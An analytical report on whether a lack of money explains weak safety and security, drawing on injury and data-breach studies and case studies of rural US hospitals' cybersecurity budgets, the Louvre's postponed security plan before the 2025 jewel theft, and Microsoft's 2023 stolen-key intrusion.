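Companies listed on a stock exchange are under particular pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts. When eBay missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share, its share price fell 22%. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether this pressure puts workers at greater risk of injury. They matched profit figures for 868 companies to 35,350 yearly injury records from individual workplaces, covering 2002 to 2011. The records came from the Occupational Safety and Health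 Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety.

Injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that met or only just beat their earnings forecasts, according to the researchers' own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* gives the raw figures as one worker in 24 injured each year, against one in 27 at other companies, including those that missed their forecasts. If a lack of cash were the main cause, injuries should have been most common at the companies that missed, but they were not, so a margin target explains the pattern better.

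Among companies that landed just above their forecasts, injuries were higher where discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, had been cut and where each employee produced more. The accounts do not list safety spending separately, so any cuts to safety are inferred. The link between meeting forecasts and injuries may also not be causal, because no outside event pushed companies to land just above their forecasts, and a busy year could raise both profits and injuries.

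The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers seem to sacrifice less safety to meet a target when injuries cost the company more.

Madsen found a similar pattern in a study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, according to a summary by Brigham Young University (BYU). Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its goal. Each 10% that profits moved away from the goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. This complicates Rose's result, because airlines doing much worse than usual were also safer. Rose looked for a steady rise or fall in accidents as margins changed, so her method would miss a peak in the middle.

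Analysts may also improve workplace safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal oversight is weak. Pressure to meet analysts' forecasts could tempt managers to cut corners, while questions from analysts could discourage it.

### Fewer injuries after buyouts

Debt does not necessarily make workplaces more dangerous. Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money, which the acquired company then has to repay. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries fell after such buyouts. The study compares the workplaces of listed US companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007 with others of similar size in the same industry.

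Before a buyout, these workplaces had about 6.7 injuries a year per 100 employees. Over the next four years the rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00, or 11–15%, relative to the comparison group. The improvement appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. OSHA inspectors who arrived unannounced also found 22–29% fewer serious violations, which suggests that companies weren't simply reporting fewer injuries.

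This does not refute the earlier finding about debt. Injuries fell less after buyouts that involved more borrowing, though the data are incomplete. Executives told the researchers that the new owners monitored operations more closely and concentrated on the core business. Such changes could easily outweigh the effect of extra debt. Private equity firms may also choose to buy companies whose operations are easy to improve.

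Injuries fell most after buyouts of companies that had probably been under short-term pressure, such as those followed by many analysts or owned by shareholders who traded often. Buyouts of companies that were already private produced no clear improvement. Relief from short-term pressure might explain this pattern. Cohn and colleagues call that explanation speculative, but *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) offers some support from the US coal industry. Mines became less safe under listed companies' ownership, mainly where productivity rose most. Leaving the stock market may therefore ease short-term pressure that harms safety, but the company's new debt may also put safety at risk.

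### From accidents to breaches

Security differs from workplace safety because attackers choose their targets, and thieves prefer companies with more to steal. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* finds that attacks are more common at well-known firms and at those with more intangible assets, such as patents and brands. UCCS's *How data breaches inform company methods and policies* reports that Peng and colleagues studied 1,014 breaches at US companies and found that repeated breaches were more likely at large firms and at those that spent more on research and advertising. A simple comparison could therefore show more breaches at richer firms, even if every extra dollar they spent on security reduced their risk.

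Breaches can also go unseen. *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance* (Shaikh and Siponen, 2023) cites an industry estimate that intruders spend an average of 146 days inside a network before anyone notices them. Because better monitoring finds more breaches, a company that cuts its monitoring may report fewer. Rose had a milder version of this problem with airline incidents, because careful airlines may report more of them.

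Companies also tend to spend more after a breach, so spending and breaches rise together. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues write that they know of no earlier statistical evidence that investment in cyber defences makes an incident less likely. They tried to isolate cause and effect in a survey of Israeli firms by using answers about a government security directive that would affect a firm's precautions. This approach addresses whether precautions work but does not show whether a lack of money prevents firms from taking them.

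Shaikh and Siponen studied how firms respond to a breach, using 722 answers to a British government survey from 2018 to 2020. Firms described their most disruptive breach of the past year, estimated its cost and said what they had done since. Only 4.2%, or about 30 firms, had increased security spending. The survey sorted costs into 12 bands, from under £100 to £5 million or more, and the odds that a firm had increased spending were about 27% higher with each step up in band.

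Cost appeared to matter more when an outsider had discovered the breach, perhaps because this exposed a weakness in the firm's own monitoring. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the paper's significance figures match a one-sided test and the difference would miss the 5% threshold under the more usual two-sided test. The main result on cost would still pass. The analysis covers 496 answers because the software dropped categories in which no firm had raised its spending.

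The result suggests that firms learn how much they could lose, which is L in Gordon and Loeb's model, partly by suffering losses. It is little evidence about cash limits, because the analysis includes the number of employees but not revenue, profit or cash, and the survey did not follow the same firms over time. The breaches also typically cost only a few hundred to a few thousand pounds, so many firms may have had no good reason to spend more on security.

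Money spent after a breach may not all go to security either. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) uses job advertisements to show that breached firms look for more security staff, but also more lawyers and public relations workers. Public scrutiny pushed firms towards hiring people who would fix the underlying problem.

Reviews of the field do not settle the question. Liu and Babar's *Corporate cybersecurity risk and data breaches* organises 203 empirical studies from 12 disciplines by what drives cyber risk, what attacks do to companies and how companies learn from them, but it does not estimate how a shortage of cash changes the chance of a breach. *A Review of Research on Data Security Risk* covers more than 130 studies, mainly on how breaches affect a firm's value and its investors rather than how a firm's finances affect its security. No study has come to light that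 measures how an unexpected gain or loss of cash affects a company's security. Researchers could attempt one without relying on reported breaches, for example by scanning companies' public servers for unrepaired flaws before and after a tax change.

The accident studies are the best available guide to whether a cash shortage makes security better or worse. Cohn and Wardlaw think safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure, and the same is true of security. Security may be even more tempting to cut, because an injured worker can claim compensation from the employer, while much of the harm from a breach often falls on customers who never learn which company lost their data.

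The percentages are much less likely to carry over. They are averages across thousands of workplaces, where a little less maintenance or training usually means a few more injuries. If a defence works only when complete, a small budget cut could remove all the protection, while a small windfall might add none.

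## Rural hospitals: security on thin or negative margins

Rural hospitals in the United States come closer than the companies in the accident studies to having their security spending limited only by a lack of cash. Most have no share price to protect and no lucrative new product competing for the same money, and about two in five ran at a loss in 2025. Low margins alone do not prove that a lack of cash is what limits spending, though, because the price of protection and the harm it prevents also matter.

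### How a small hospital earns its money

A rural hospital earns most of its income by treating patients and billing their insurers. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, sets its own prices, and private insurers negotiate theirs. *The rural hospital cybersecurity landscape*, a Microsoft white paper (Burchfield, Clark and Kreofsky, 2025), describes low payment rates and frequent refusals to pay claims. Costs are largely fixed. An emergency department needs a doctor and nurses overnight whether two patients arrive or twenty, and a hospital with few patients has to spread that cost over few bills.

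The median rural hospital had an operating margin of 2.0% in 2025, up from −0.1% in 2023, according to HFMA's *Why rural hospital finances improved in 2025* (2026), which uses figures from the health-care consultancy Chartis. TechTarget's *41% of rural hospitals in red ahead of Medicaid policy shift* reports that the share of rural hospitals running at a loss fell from 46% to 41% in a year.

Rural hospitals tend to have higher margins in the 40 states that expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to cover more adults. Fierce Healthcare's *With 417 rural hospitals at risk of closing, Rural Health Transformation funds* reports that 34.9% of rural hospitals in those states lose money and the median margin is 2.9%. In the other ten states, 52.2% lose money and the median is −0.7%, with Alabama's at −6.2%. The recent improvement may not last, because Congress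 has cut future Medicaid spending. Chartis' *State of the State 2026* (2026) forecasts that a new federal fund for rural health care will not fully cover the losses.

### A budget for one hospital

Suppose an independent rural hospital with 50 beds has revenue of $40 million and the median margin of 2%. It might spend $22 million on salaries and benefits, $6 million on drugs and supplies, $6 million on contracted doctors and other services, and $5.2 million on buildings, equipment, insurance and interest. That leaves $800,000, from which the hospital must repay loans, build up reserves and replace whatever breaks unexpectedly.

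Burchfield and colleagues estimate that a hospital of this size, with about 200 computer users, could fix its most serious weaknesses for $30,000 to $40,000. The fixes, which they describe as a stop-gap, include adding a second login check and separating ordinary accounts from those that can change the whole system. Microsoft sells products that do these things, so it has an interest in making the fixes look affordable. The white paper also gives a total of $40 million to $45 million for 1,000 independent hospitals, which is at least $40,000 each and does not quite match the estimate for a single hospital.

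A lasting programme costs far more. When New York State's health department drafted security rules for hospitals, it estimated that a hospital with 10 to 100 beds would pay $200,000 to $500,000 a year, after start-up costs that range from $250,000 to $10 million across hospitals of all sizes. The New York State Dental Association's *NYSDOH Issues Revised Proposed Hospital Cybersecurity Regulations* (2024) reproduces these figures. The table applies both estimates to the invented hospital, once with the median national margin and once with the median margin in states that did not expand Medicaid.

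| Security measures | Cost | Share of the $800,000 surplus at a 2% margin | Yearly loss at a −0.7% margin, starting from $280,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's basic fixes | About $35,000, once | 4% | $315,000 |
| Full programme in a normal year | $200,000–500,000 | 25–63% | $480,000–780,000 |
| Full programme in its first year, with the cheapest start-up | $450,000–750,000 | 56–94% | $730,000–1,030,000 |

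At 0.69% of revenue, the average in the 2025 survey by IANS and Artico Search, the hospital's security budget would be $276,000. That would cover a cheap version of the full programme only if the hospital spent nothing else on security.

If a nurse costs $100,000 a year with benefits, a $400,000 security programme costs about as much as keeping one nurse on duty on one ward day and night. That takes at least four full-time nurses, because a week has 168 hours. Hospitals already make cuts this large and larger. More than 300 rural hospitals have stopped delivering babies, according to Chartis.

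Decisions made outside a rural hospital can easily cost it more than the cheaper security measures. Chartis calculates that a 2% cut in Medicare payments costs Alabama's 45 rural hospitals $6.9 million, or about $154,000 each, which is more than four times the price of Microsoft's fixes. Medicare absorbs part of any new expense at critical access hospitals, because it pays them roughly what its patients cost to treat. These hospitals can have no more than 25 beds, so a 50-bed hospital doesn't qualify.

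### Why cheap fixes go undone

A hospital with an $800,000 surplus can afford to spend $35,000 on security, but many hospitals lack basic protections. Microsoft's partners assessed more than 250 rural hospitals and found that only 43% adequately scanned for known flaws and fixed them, and only 29% adequately separated ordinary accounts from those with administrative privileges. These hospitals had volunteered for a free assessment, so they may not be typical.

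Lack of staff is part of the explanation. Greenwood Leflore, a public hospital in Mississippi, nearly closed in 2022. Its director of information systems told Microsoft that his small department would have needed at least 18 to 24 months just to start on the main risks in its assessment. At Lakewood, a hospital in a Minnesota town of about 3,000 people, new tools were expected to take six to eight months to install, and outside help cut that estimate to 10 to 12 weeks.

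A richer hospital could have hired a contractor years earlier, so this apparent capacity limit is also a budget limit. Rural hospitals struggle to recruit computer specialists, so a grant that pays only for software might leave them with tools that nobody has time to run. Microsoft offers discounts of up to 75% and a free year of its advanced security software for some hospitals, but those hospitals must also find the money to keep the software when the free year ends. The free tools that AI companies offered to essential services in 2026 also need someone to install them.

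Managers' attention is scarce as well. Burchfield and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which leaders of rural health organisations worried most about staff, collecting revenue and digital capabilities. Security was a "simmering" problem that they expected to deal with after more urgent ones.

### Is the full programme worth its price?

The value of security spending to a hospital depends heavily on how often attacks happen. Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's computers until the organisation pays the attackers. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports 163 victims among 4,531 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021, or about 0.6% a year.

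An attack can be ruinous. Sky Lakes, a 90-bed hospital in Oregon, refused to pay a ransom in 2020. It worked on paper for 28 days, rebuilt or replaced 2,500 computers and spent $10 million. If the invented hospital faced a 0.6% yearly chance of a $10 million loss, its expected loss would be $60,000 a year. Halving that risk would save $30,000 a year. Microsoft's fixes would pay for themselves in about 14 months if they worked that well, but a $200,000 programme would never do so.

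More recent figures from New York suggest a higher rate, of at least 6% a year. The health department responded to more than one incident a month in 2023, and its cost estimates cover 191 hospitals. At that rate, with the same $10 million loss, halving the risk would save an average of $300,000 a year, which could justify the full programme. But most incidents probably cost much less than the one at Sky Lakes. In an early version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimate that an average hospital with revenue of $228 million loses about $1.5 million of income in an attack, not counting repairs.

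New York's officials argued that the consequences of an attack "far outweigh" the cost of compliance, since a few weeks without billing can cost tens of millions of dollars. But hospitals pay for compliance every year, and most will not suffer such an attack in a given year. Considering only the hospital's finances, the case for the basic fixes is strong, but the case for the full programme is uncertain. Harm to patients could justify the full programme.

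### Deaths during ransomware attacks

In the published version of the study, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked attacks between 2016 and 2021 to the bills hospitals sent to Medicare. During an attack, staff can lose access to records, scans and the systems that dispense drugs. Hospitals also turn ambulances away, which changes the mix of patients, so simply comparing deaths before and after an attack is misleading.

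The study therefore focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. These patients tend to be sicker than average, because people with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day. To allow for this, the study compared them with patients the same hospital had discharged in the previous five weeks, and made the same comparison at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state that were not attacked. A larger difference at the attacked hospital would probably be due to the attack.

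Neprash and colleagues report in their appendix that the in-hospital death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points among patients who were in hospital when an attack began (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 2.1). The average death rate was 3.74%, so this is an increase of about a third, or roughly one extra death for every 80 patients. The estimate was 1.40 points when the comparison group was hospitals attacked later.

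The result depends partly on two attacks that hit many hospitals at once. Without them, the main estimate falls only to 1.15 points, but its interval just includes zero. With the other comparison group, the interval still excludes zero. The early version found a smaller increase of 0.77 points in its main comparison, and no similar rise in deaths within 30 days. Some patients may therefore have died a little sooner than they otherwise would have, or died in hospital instead of at home because the attack delayed their discharge. The evidence that attacks kill patients is good, but how many they kill is much less certain.

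This evidence also comes mostly from larger hospitals. Critical access hospitals made up 6.8% of the hospitals attacked and 28.2% of the others in the same states. Attacked hospitals also had higher revenue and were more often profitable, so poor finances did not obviously attract attackers. An attack on a rural hospital could still be more dangerous for patients. In most of the areas studied, nearby hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients the attacked hospital could not treat, but Sky Lakes is 72 miles from the nearest other hospital. McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*, reports that Neprash has begun a project on rural hospitals and others that serve many poor patients.

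### When security slows care

Security also takes up the time of doctors and nurses. Suppose a new check adds ten seconds to each login and a nurse logs in 60 times a shift. The nurse then loses ten minutes a shift, and the security budget does not include that time.

Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) studied 3,025 hospitals between 2012 and 2016, comparing changes in the quality of care at those that had suffered a data breach with changes at those that had not. After a breach, the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days rose by 0.23 to 0.36 percentage points relative to the other hospitals, according to Alder, writing in the HIPAA Journal. Better treatment had been lowering that death rate by about 0.4 points a year, so the increase was equal to most of a year's improvement. Patients also waited longer for an electrocardiogram, the test that detects a heart attack.

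The researchers suspect that new security measures slowed staff down, and Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019) gives the same explanation. But the federal records they used show only which hospitals had a breach, which could be anything from hacking to a lost laptop, and not what each hospital changed afterwards. A related paper, Choi and Johnson's *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?* (2019), suggests that repair costs may also have drawn money away from patients. If so, part of the harm came from the breach itself, which is a reason to spend more on preventing breaches.

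A hospital can choose security that interferes less with care. For example, staff can log in by tapping a badge, which is quicker than typing a code from a phone. But badge readers cost money, so a poor hospital may end up with the slower method, which takes up more of its nurses' time.

### New York's rules and grants

New York adopted its hospital security rules in October 2024. The requirement to report serious incidents within 72 hours took effect immediately. Hospitals had until 2 October 2025 to write a security programme, appoint a security chief, assess their risks and require multifactor authentication (Chilakamarri, Cohen and Pfeiffer, 2024, *New York adopts cybersecurity regulations for general hospitals*).

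Hospitals supported the aim but complained about cost and staffing. Before adopting the rules, the department agreed to let hospitals use an outside contractor as security chief and choose their own technology. It declined a request for later deadlines at hospitals with fewer resources, though it accepted that large hospital groups and city hospitals would find the rules easier to follow.

It also pointed to $650 million in state funding for hospital technology, including security. In December 2025, two months after the deadline, the state announced more than $300 million for 22 projects, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York hospitals to receive $300M for IT, security upgrades*. The Central New York Business Journal lists several upstate hospitals as recipients, including Claxton-Hepburn Medical Center in Ogdensburg. The money also pays for telehealth and patient records. HealthExec's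 *New York invests over $309M in statewide health projects* mentions $33 million to connect hospitals to Epic, a records system.

The department's estimates imply running costs of about $240–260 million a year across the state, most of them at large hospitals. One round of grants could not cover that for long. But small and medium hospitals account for at most $34 million a year, so $300 million spent only on their security would have lasted almost nine years. The state had enough money to help the hospitals that were shortest of cash, but it spread the money over other goals and paid it as project grants, which are poorly suited to recurring costs.

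### The delayed federal rule

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) Security Rule sets federal standards for protecting electronic patient records. In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services published a proposal to tighten the rule. It would be the first major change since 2013, and critics say it could cost billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health Providers Fret Over Cost of Cybersecurity in Privacy Rule* (2026).

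HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on its HIPAA Security Rule update, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. CHIME, an association of health-care technology executives, was among the groups that warned of the financial burden on hospitals, Digital Health Insights reports in *HHS pushes sweeping HIPAA Security Rule update to 2027* (2026).

HHS had planned to issue the final rule in May 2026, but in its 2026 regulatory agenda it moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a "long-term action" (McDermott, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that such dates are only projections. Hospitals outside New York therefore have more time before they must meet stricter federal standards, but the delay does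 not help them pay for security.

### Mandates without money

The invented hospital has fewer ways to fund extra security than a software company, which can raise its prices or accept a smaller profit. The hospital cannot change what Medicare pays, has little bargaining power with private insurers and may have no profit to give up. If a rule obliges it to spend $400,000 a year on security, it has to take the money from something that no rule protects, such as the night shift on a maternity ward or the replacement of an old scanner. If it cut the maternity shift, the regulator would see better security, but security reports would not include the patients who now had to drive an hour to give birth.

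New York's officials replied that an attack disrupts care too, and that flexible rules and grants would reduce the cost. McGlave and colleagues also favour minimum standards and requirements to plan for an attack. Their findings provide another argument for such rules, because a hospital's weak security burdens its neighbours and more funding alone would not correct that. About 4% of US hospitals suffered a ransomware attack in the six years they studied, but one in four hospital markets felt the effects as patients went elsewhere.

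This is a good argument for a rule, but also for sharing the bill, since the neighbours and their patients benefit. The cheapest measures on Microsoft's list could reasonably be compulsory everywhere, provided that hospitals without computer staff get help installing them. Microsoft's estimate for all 2,100 rural hospitals is $70–75 million, about a quarter of what New York awarded in a single round of grants. For the full programme, a small hospital needs dependable yearly funding or a security team shared with other hospitals. Without either, a strict rule might force it to spend money on security that it needs for patient care.

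## The Louvre: a security plan that lost to other projects

Unlike the many rural hospitals that would spend more on security if they had the money, the Louvre in Paris could have spent more. At the end of 2024 the museum held €268 million in cash, enough to cover its expenses for more than a year, but over the previous seven years it had paid only €3 million towards a plan to replace its ageing security equipment. On 19 October 2025, thieves stole French crown jewels worth €88 million, according to *Louvre heist a 'deafening wake-up call'* (Connor, 2025).

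The most detailed account of the museum's choices is *L'établissement public du musée du Louvre* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, covering 2018 to 2024. The auditors began work in September 2024 and approved the final text eleven days after the theft. The theft may have influenced what they emphasised, but the spending figures predate it.

Auditors found that 39% of the Louvre's 465 exhibition rooms had at least one camera in 2024, up from 34% in 2019. The museum had added 138 cameras, but 55 of them went to three rooms in the temporary exhibition hall under the glass pyramid. A lack of indoor cameras probably doesn't fully explain the theft, because the thieves struck in the Denon wing, where 62% of rooms had one, more than in either of the other wings. An earlier audit had also criticised the equipment protecting the outside of the building.

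### Where the money went

The table shows what the museum paid from its own budget between 2018 and 2024, using the figures of the Cour des comptes.

| Purpose | Paid, 2018–2024 | Estimated full cost of the projects | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying works of art | €105.4 million | – | – |
| New and renovated displays | €63.5 million | €158.5 million | 40% |
| Restoring the palace as a historic monument | €59.5 million | €120.7 million | 49% |
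| Storage, visitor and staff areas | €41.2 million | €70.7 million | 58% |
| All technical upkeep, including the security plan | €26.7 million | €269.6 million | 10% |
| Security equipment plan alone | €3.0 million | €83 million | 4% |

The last row leaves out some security spending. The museum installed cameras while renovating rooms, and its accounts do not list their cost separately. It also spent €11 million on work on the palace gates and on a way to close a terrace by the Tuileries garden at night. The table counts this money under visitor and staff areas. More than half of the museum's employees worked in reception and surveillance.

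The museum therefore neglected security equipment more than security as a whole. Pierre Moscovici, head of the Cour des comptes, likewise said that outdated systems, not a lack of staff, had made the theft possible, according to an Associated Press report carried by KATC. The museum's IT security had a similar problem. Managers had rated outside cyberattacks as their most serious risk since 2021 but did not hire a full-time head of IT security until April 2024.

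### Eight years from warning to tender

The Louvre asked for a security audit in October 2015, and a government institute for security studies delivered the results in early 2017. The institute found that the museum had no overall security plan, and that its barriers, cameras, intrusion detectors and access controls were old and unsuitable. It wanted the most serious weaknesses dealt with by the end of 2017. It warned that an attack could have dramatic consequences and predicted that some of the people involved would resist change.

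The museum spent the next two years defining a policy and starting studies. In 2019 it hired a project manager and estimated the cost at €29 million. It appointed a design firm in December 2020, and the design work, which included a change of scope, lasted from 2021 to 2023. The tender documents were ready by the end of 2023, but the museum waited until December 2024 to invite bids. By October 2025 the estimated cost had reached €83 million, and the museum expected to start work in the first half of 2026 and finish in 2032.

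In the same month as the tender, managers showed the museum's investment committee a budget for 2025 to 2029 with about €103 million for acquisitions and related scientific work, €80 million for displays and €23 million for all the technical plans together. They said they might postpone the security plan unless the state provided exceptional funding. In February 2025 the museum still said that work would begin only if the state paid.

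### Who could have moved the money

The museum's president-director had the most power to change these priorities. The director chairs the board and the acquisitions committee, and decides which rooms to renovate. Jean-Luc Martinez held the post until 2021, when Laurence des Cars replaced him. Euronews (2025) reports that the auditors criticised both directors for favouring projects that appealed to donors and the media. Since the two made similar choices, the incentives of the job probably mattered more than their personal tastes.

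The director also had wide discretion over the income from licensing the Louvre's name. The Louvre Abu Dhabi, a museum in the United Arab Emirates, had paid €467.5 million to use the name by the end of 2024. The Louvre assigned €260 million to its endowment and still had €132.6 million in cash. According to the Cour des comptes, the Louvre had never used the licence income to modernise its technical installations or restore the palace, although €15 million of it helped to buy a painting by the medieval artist Cimabue in 2023. The Louvre planned to put the remaining cash and all future payments towards a new entrance and a separate room for the *Mona Lisa*, at a total cost of €667 million.

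The culture ministry supervises the Louvre and could have insisted on different priorities. Its performance contract with the museum included an indicator that tracked progress on all the technical plans. According to the detailed chapter of the auditors' report, the two sides narrowed this indicator to the security plan alone in 2022, but the report's summary says it was abolished. If the chapter is right, officials were tracking the security plan while it fell behind schedule.

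The museum and the state also each had a reason to let the other pay first. Buying the equipment with its own cash would have weakened the museum's case for a grant. The state had already held back pandemic aid in 2020 because the museum had so much cash.

### Why postponement was easy

The Louvre attracts donations for art but not for security equipment, and it expected none for technical work. The museum spent €105 million of its own money on artworks, and donors directly contributed another €40 million towards them, or about 38 cents for each euro the museum spent. Donors also promised €42 million for a new department of Byzantine art. In return, the museum can display donors' names in its rooms for up to 25 years.

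Restoring the palace fared better than technical upkeep, perhaps partly because it can bring in money. The museum earned about €20 million from advertisements on scaffolding during the period and spent about €30 million restoring three façades. Fire safety brought in no such income, and a fire plan the museum began drafting in 2004 was still unfinished twenty years later.

Purchases also have deadlines. When France refuses an export licence for a major work, the state has 30 months to raise the money to buy it. The Louvre failed to raise the money for Rembrandt's *Standard Bearer*, which went to the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. Everyone can see such a loss, but visitors don't notice when the museum postpones new security equipment, and the director can still buy it the following year.

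Suppose the yearly chance of an €88 million theft is 2% and new equipment would halve it. Waiting one more year adds one percentage point to that year's risk, an expected loss of €880,000. A director might reasonably accept that to keep a great painting in France, but the same reasoning would justify waiting again the next year. Over eight years, the chance of at least one theft is 15% without the equipment and 8% with it, and the museum would have run that extra risk without anyone deciding to accept it for the whole period.

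On these invented numbers, preventing thefts of this size would not justify spending €83 million. The case for the plan depends on protecting the museum's more valuable works, which money could not replace, and on guarding against other threats, such as an attack on visitors. Much of the loss from a theft also falls on the French public, which owns the collection, rather than on the museum's budget.

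Delaying the plan may have been expensive even before the theft. The Cour des comptes expects the museum's endowment to earn roughly 3–4% a year. At that rate, the €29 million the plan was expected to cost in 2019 would have earned less than €8 million by 2025, while the estimated cost rose by €54 million. Some of that increase may reflect the change of scope rather than the delay.

Postponing the plan also left security dependent on the museum's other priorities. The museum installed most new cameras during room renovations, so a room with no planned renovation could wait years for a camera.

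### How far the museum's defence goes

The museum called the auditors' report "unbalanced", according to Noce (2025) in *Louvre’s €666m plans for new entrance ‘financially unsound’*. The museum faced several constraints, but together they explain only part of the gap.

The first was legal, because the decree that governs the Louvre reserves 20% of ticket income for acquisitions. The museum applies this as 18% of its main ticket sales, because its tickets also cover temporary exhibitions. The rule accounts for €74 million of the €105 million that the museum spent on art. Some of the remaining €31 million may have been gifts for particular works, but €15 million of it, spent on the Cimabue, was income from Abu Dhabi and not such a gift. That is five times what the museum paid towards the security plan. The rule also did not apply to the €63.5 million for displays. The government could have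 changed the decree, as the auditors now recommend, so the rule limited the museum more than it limited the state.

La Tribune de l'Art's *Acquisitions, collateral victims of the Cour des comptes report (and the Louvre’s)* endorses almost all of the auditors' conclusions but argues that their finding on acquisitions needs strong qualification. The museum could have kept all its purchases and still paid for more security by delaying some displays or using its cash.

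The museum also had reason to expect help from the state. Its performance contract for 2015–2019 set out the principle that the two would split the cost of technical work equally, but this never happened. Instead, the state gave about €1.7 million a year for ordinary investment. The state's half of the 2019 estimate for the security plan would have been €14.5 million, almost five times what the museum paid.

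The pandemic left the Louvre short of money for a time. The museum closed for 324 days in 2020 and 2021 and lost more than €170 million in income, of which the state replaced €129 million. Its cash fell to €88 million at the end of 2020, so caution was understandable then. But the museum had held more than €170 million in cash in each of the two years before the pandemic, and it had €251 million by the end of 2022.

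The age of the building and the procurement process explain more of the delay. The Louvre is a listed palace full of visitors, so engineers need time to plan where to run cables and how to keep rooms open. The museum also had to finish the design before it could invite bids, and the contracts took about another year. No competent manager would have spent the whole €83 million by 2024, so the 4% figure looks worse than it is. The museum now expects the work to take about six years, so even if it had begun in 2020, it might not have been complete by the time of the theft.

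However, the museum did renovate displays in the same building and under much the same rules. Renovating one room of ancient bronzes cost €4 million, and altering it soon afterwards cost another €2.65 million, partly because the new display cases were not transparent enough for security cameras. In total, the room cost more than twice as much as the museum paid towards the security plan in seven years. Procurement rules also do not explain why the tender documents sat unused for most of 2024.

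Staff shortages may also have slowed the work. The museum told the auditors that its bonuses were about 20% below the ministry's median and that it struggled to recruit people in construction and computing. It could have eased the shortages by handing façade restoration to the state's specialist building agency, as the Cour des comptes suggests, and by starting fewer new displays.

Competition from other projects therefore explains the gap better than a shortage of money does. Design and procurement would have taken years anyway, but the museum repeatedly funded other projects first, and probably assigned its building staff to them first as well.

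### After the theft

At a National Assembly hearing in November 2025, des Cars announced more than twenty emergency measures, most of them due to start in December. They included barriers beside the most sensitive buildings within about two weeks and a security coordinator reporting directly to the museum's president. She also promised to install cameras around the perimeter earlier than planned. The speed of these decisions weakens the argument that the building's age prevented any quick response to the 2017 audit.

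The museum also changed its longer-term priorities. Its original renovation programme left the Denon wing until after 2034. Des Cars told the Senate that the wing would now become a priority, according to Paint and Painting's *The questions raised by the Court of Auditors*.

Much of the new money had been planned before the theft. The museum intended to charge visitors from outside the European Economic Area more from January 2026, and expected this to raise €15–20 million a year for renovation. The government proposed another €10 million for 2026 without promising to repeat it. The first phase of renovation, which includes the security plan, needs €36 million a year, at least €6 million more than these sums would provide together. The museum could cover the difference from its cash, but that would leave less for the new entrance.

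The museum could not always spend its budget at once. On 27 November 2025 the board authorised €78.0 million of investment commitments for the year, according to the Louvre's *Budget rectificatif n°2 pour 2025* (2025). The museum committed €61.7 million, according to its *Compte financier 2025* (2026). These totals cover all investment, so the €16 million difference may have had little to do with security.

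By March 2026 the Louvre had a new president, Christophe Leribault, who signed its *Contrôle interne financier* (2026). A parliamentary inquiry into museum security had questioned Martinez and the security plan's former project manager (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 52*, 2026), and it later made forty recommendations. At a later hearing of the Assemblée nationale, a member welcomed the museum's plans for a cybersecurity service, a new security command post in October 2026 and perimeter cameras in early 2027. The cameras would arrive more than a year after the theft, even on this faster schedule.

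## Microsoft: under-investment at a highly profitable company

In 2024 a US government review concluded that Microsoft had given security investment too low a priority. The company's average daily operating profit in the year to June 2025 was more than the Louvre's cash reserve of €268 million. This suggests that weak security is not mainly a result of too little money.

Microsoft's profits were high throughout. In the year to June 2023, which ended while Microsoft was investigating the intrusion that led to that review, it made an operating profit of $89.2 billion on revenue of $217.0 billion (a margin of 41%). The next year it made $110.9 billion (45%). These figures come from Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* and include small adjustments that Microsoft makes when calculating bonuses. In the following two years, its unadjusted operating profits were $128.5 billion (46%)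 and $155.2 billion (47%) (Microsoft, 2026).

### The stolen key

When someone logs in to Microsoft's online email service, Microsoft issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the key can forge tokens. Hackers linked to the Chinese government obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government accounts too. In May and June 2023, the hackers got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and about 500 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

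The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains why a stolen seven-year-old key still worked. The US government set up the board in 2022, with members from government and the private sector, to investigate major cyber incidents. The board found that Microsoft had replaced its consumer keys by hand, and infrequently, until 2021, when that process contributed to a major outage and Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether. Microsoft had already automated key replacement for business accounts but not for consumer accounts, and no alarm warned staff that a key was old. Fixing any one of these problems would have made the stolen key useless by 2023.

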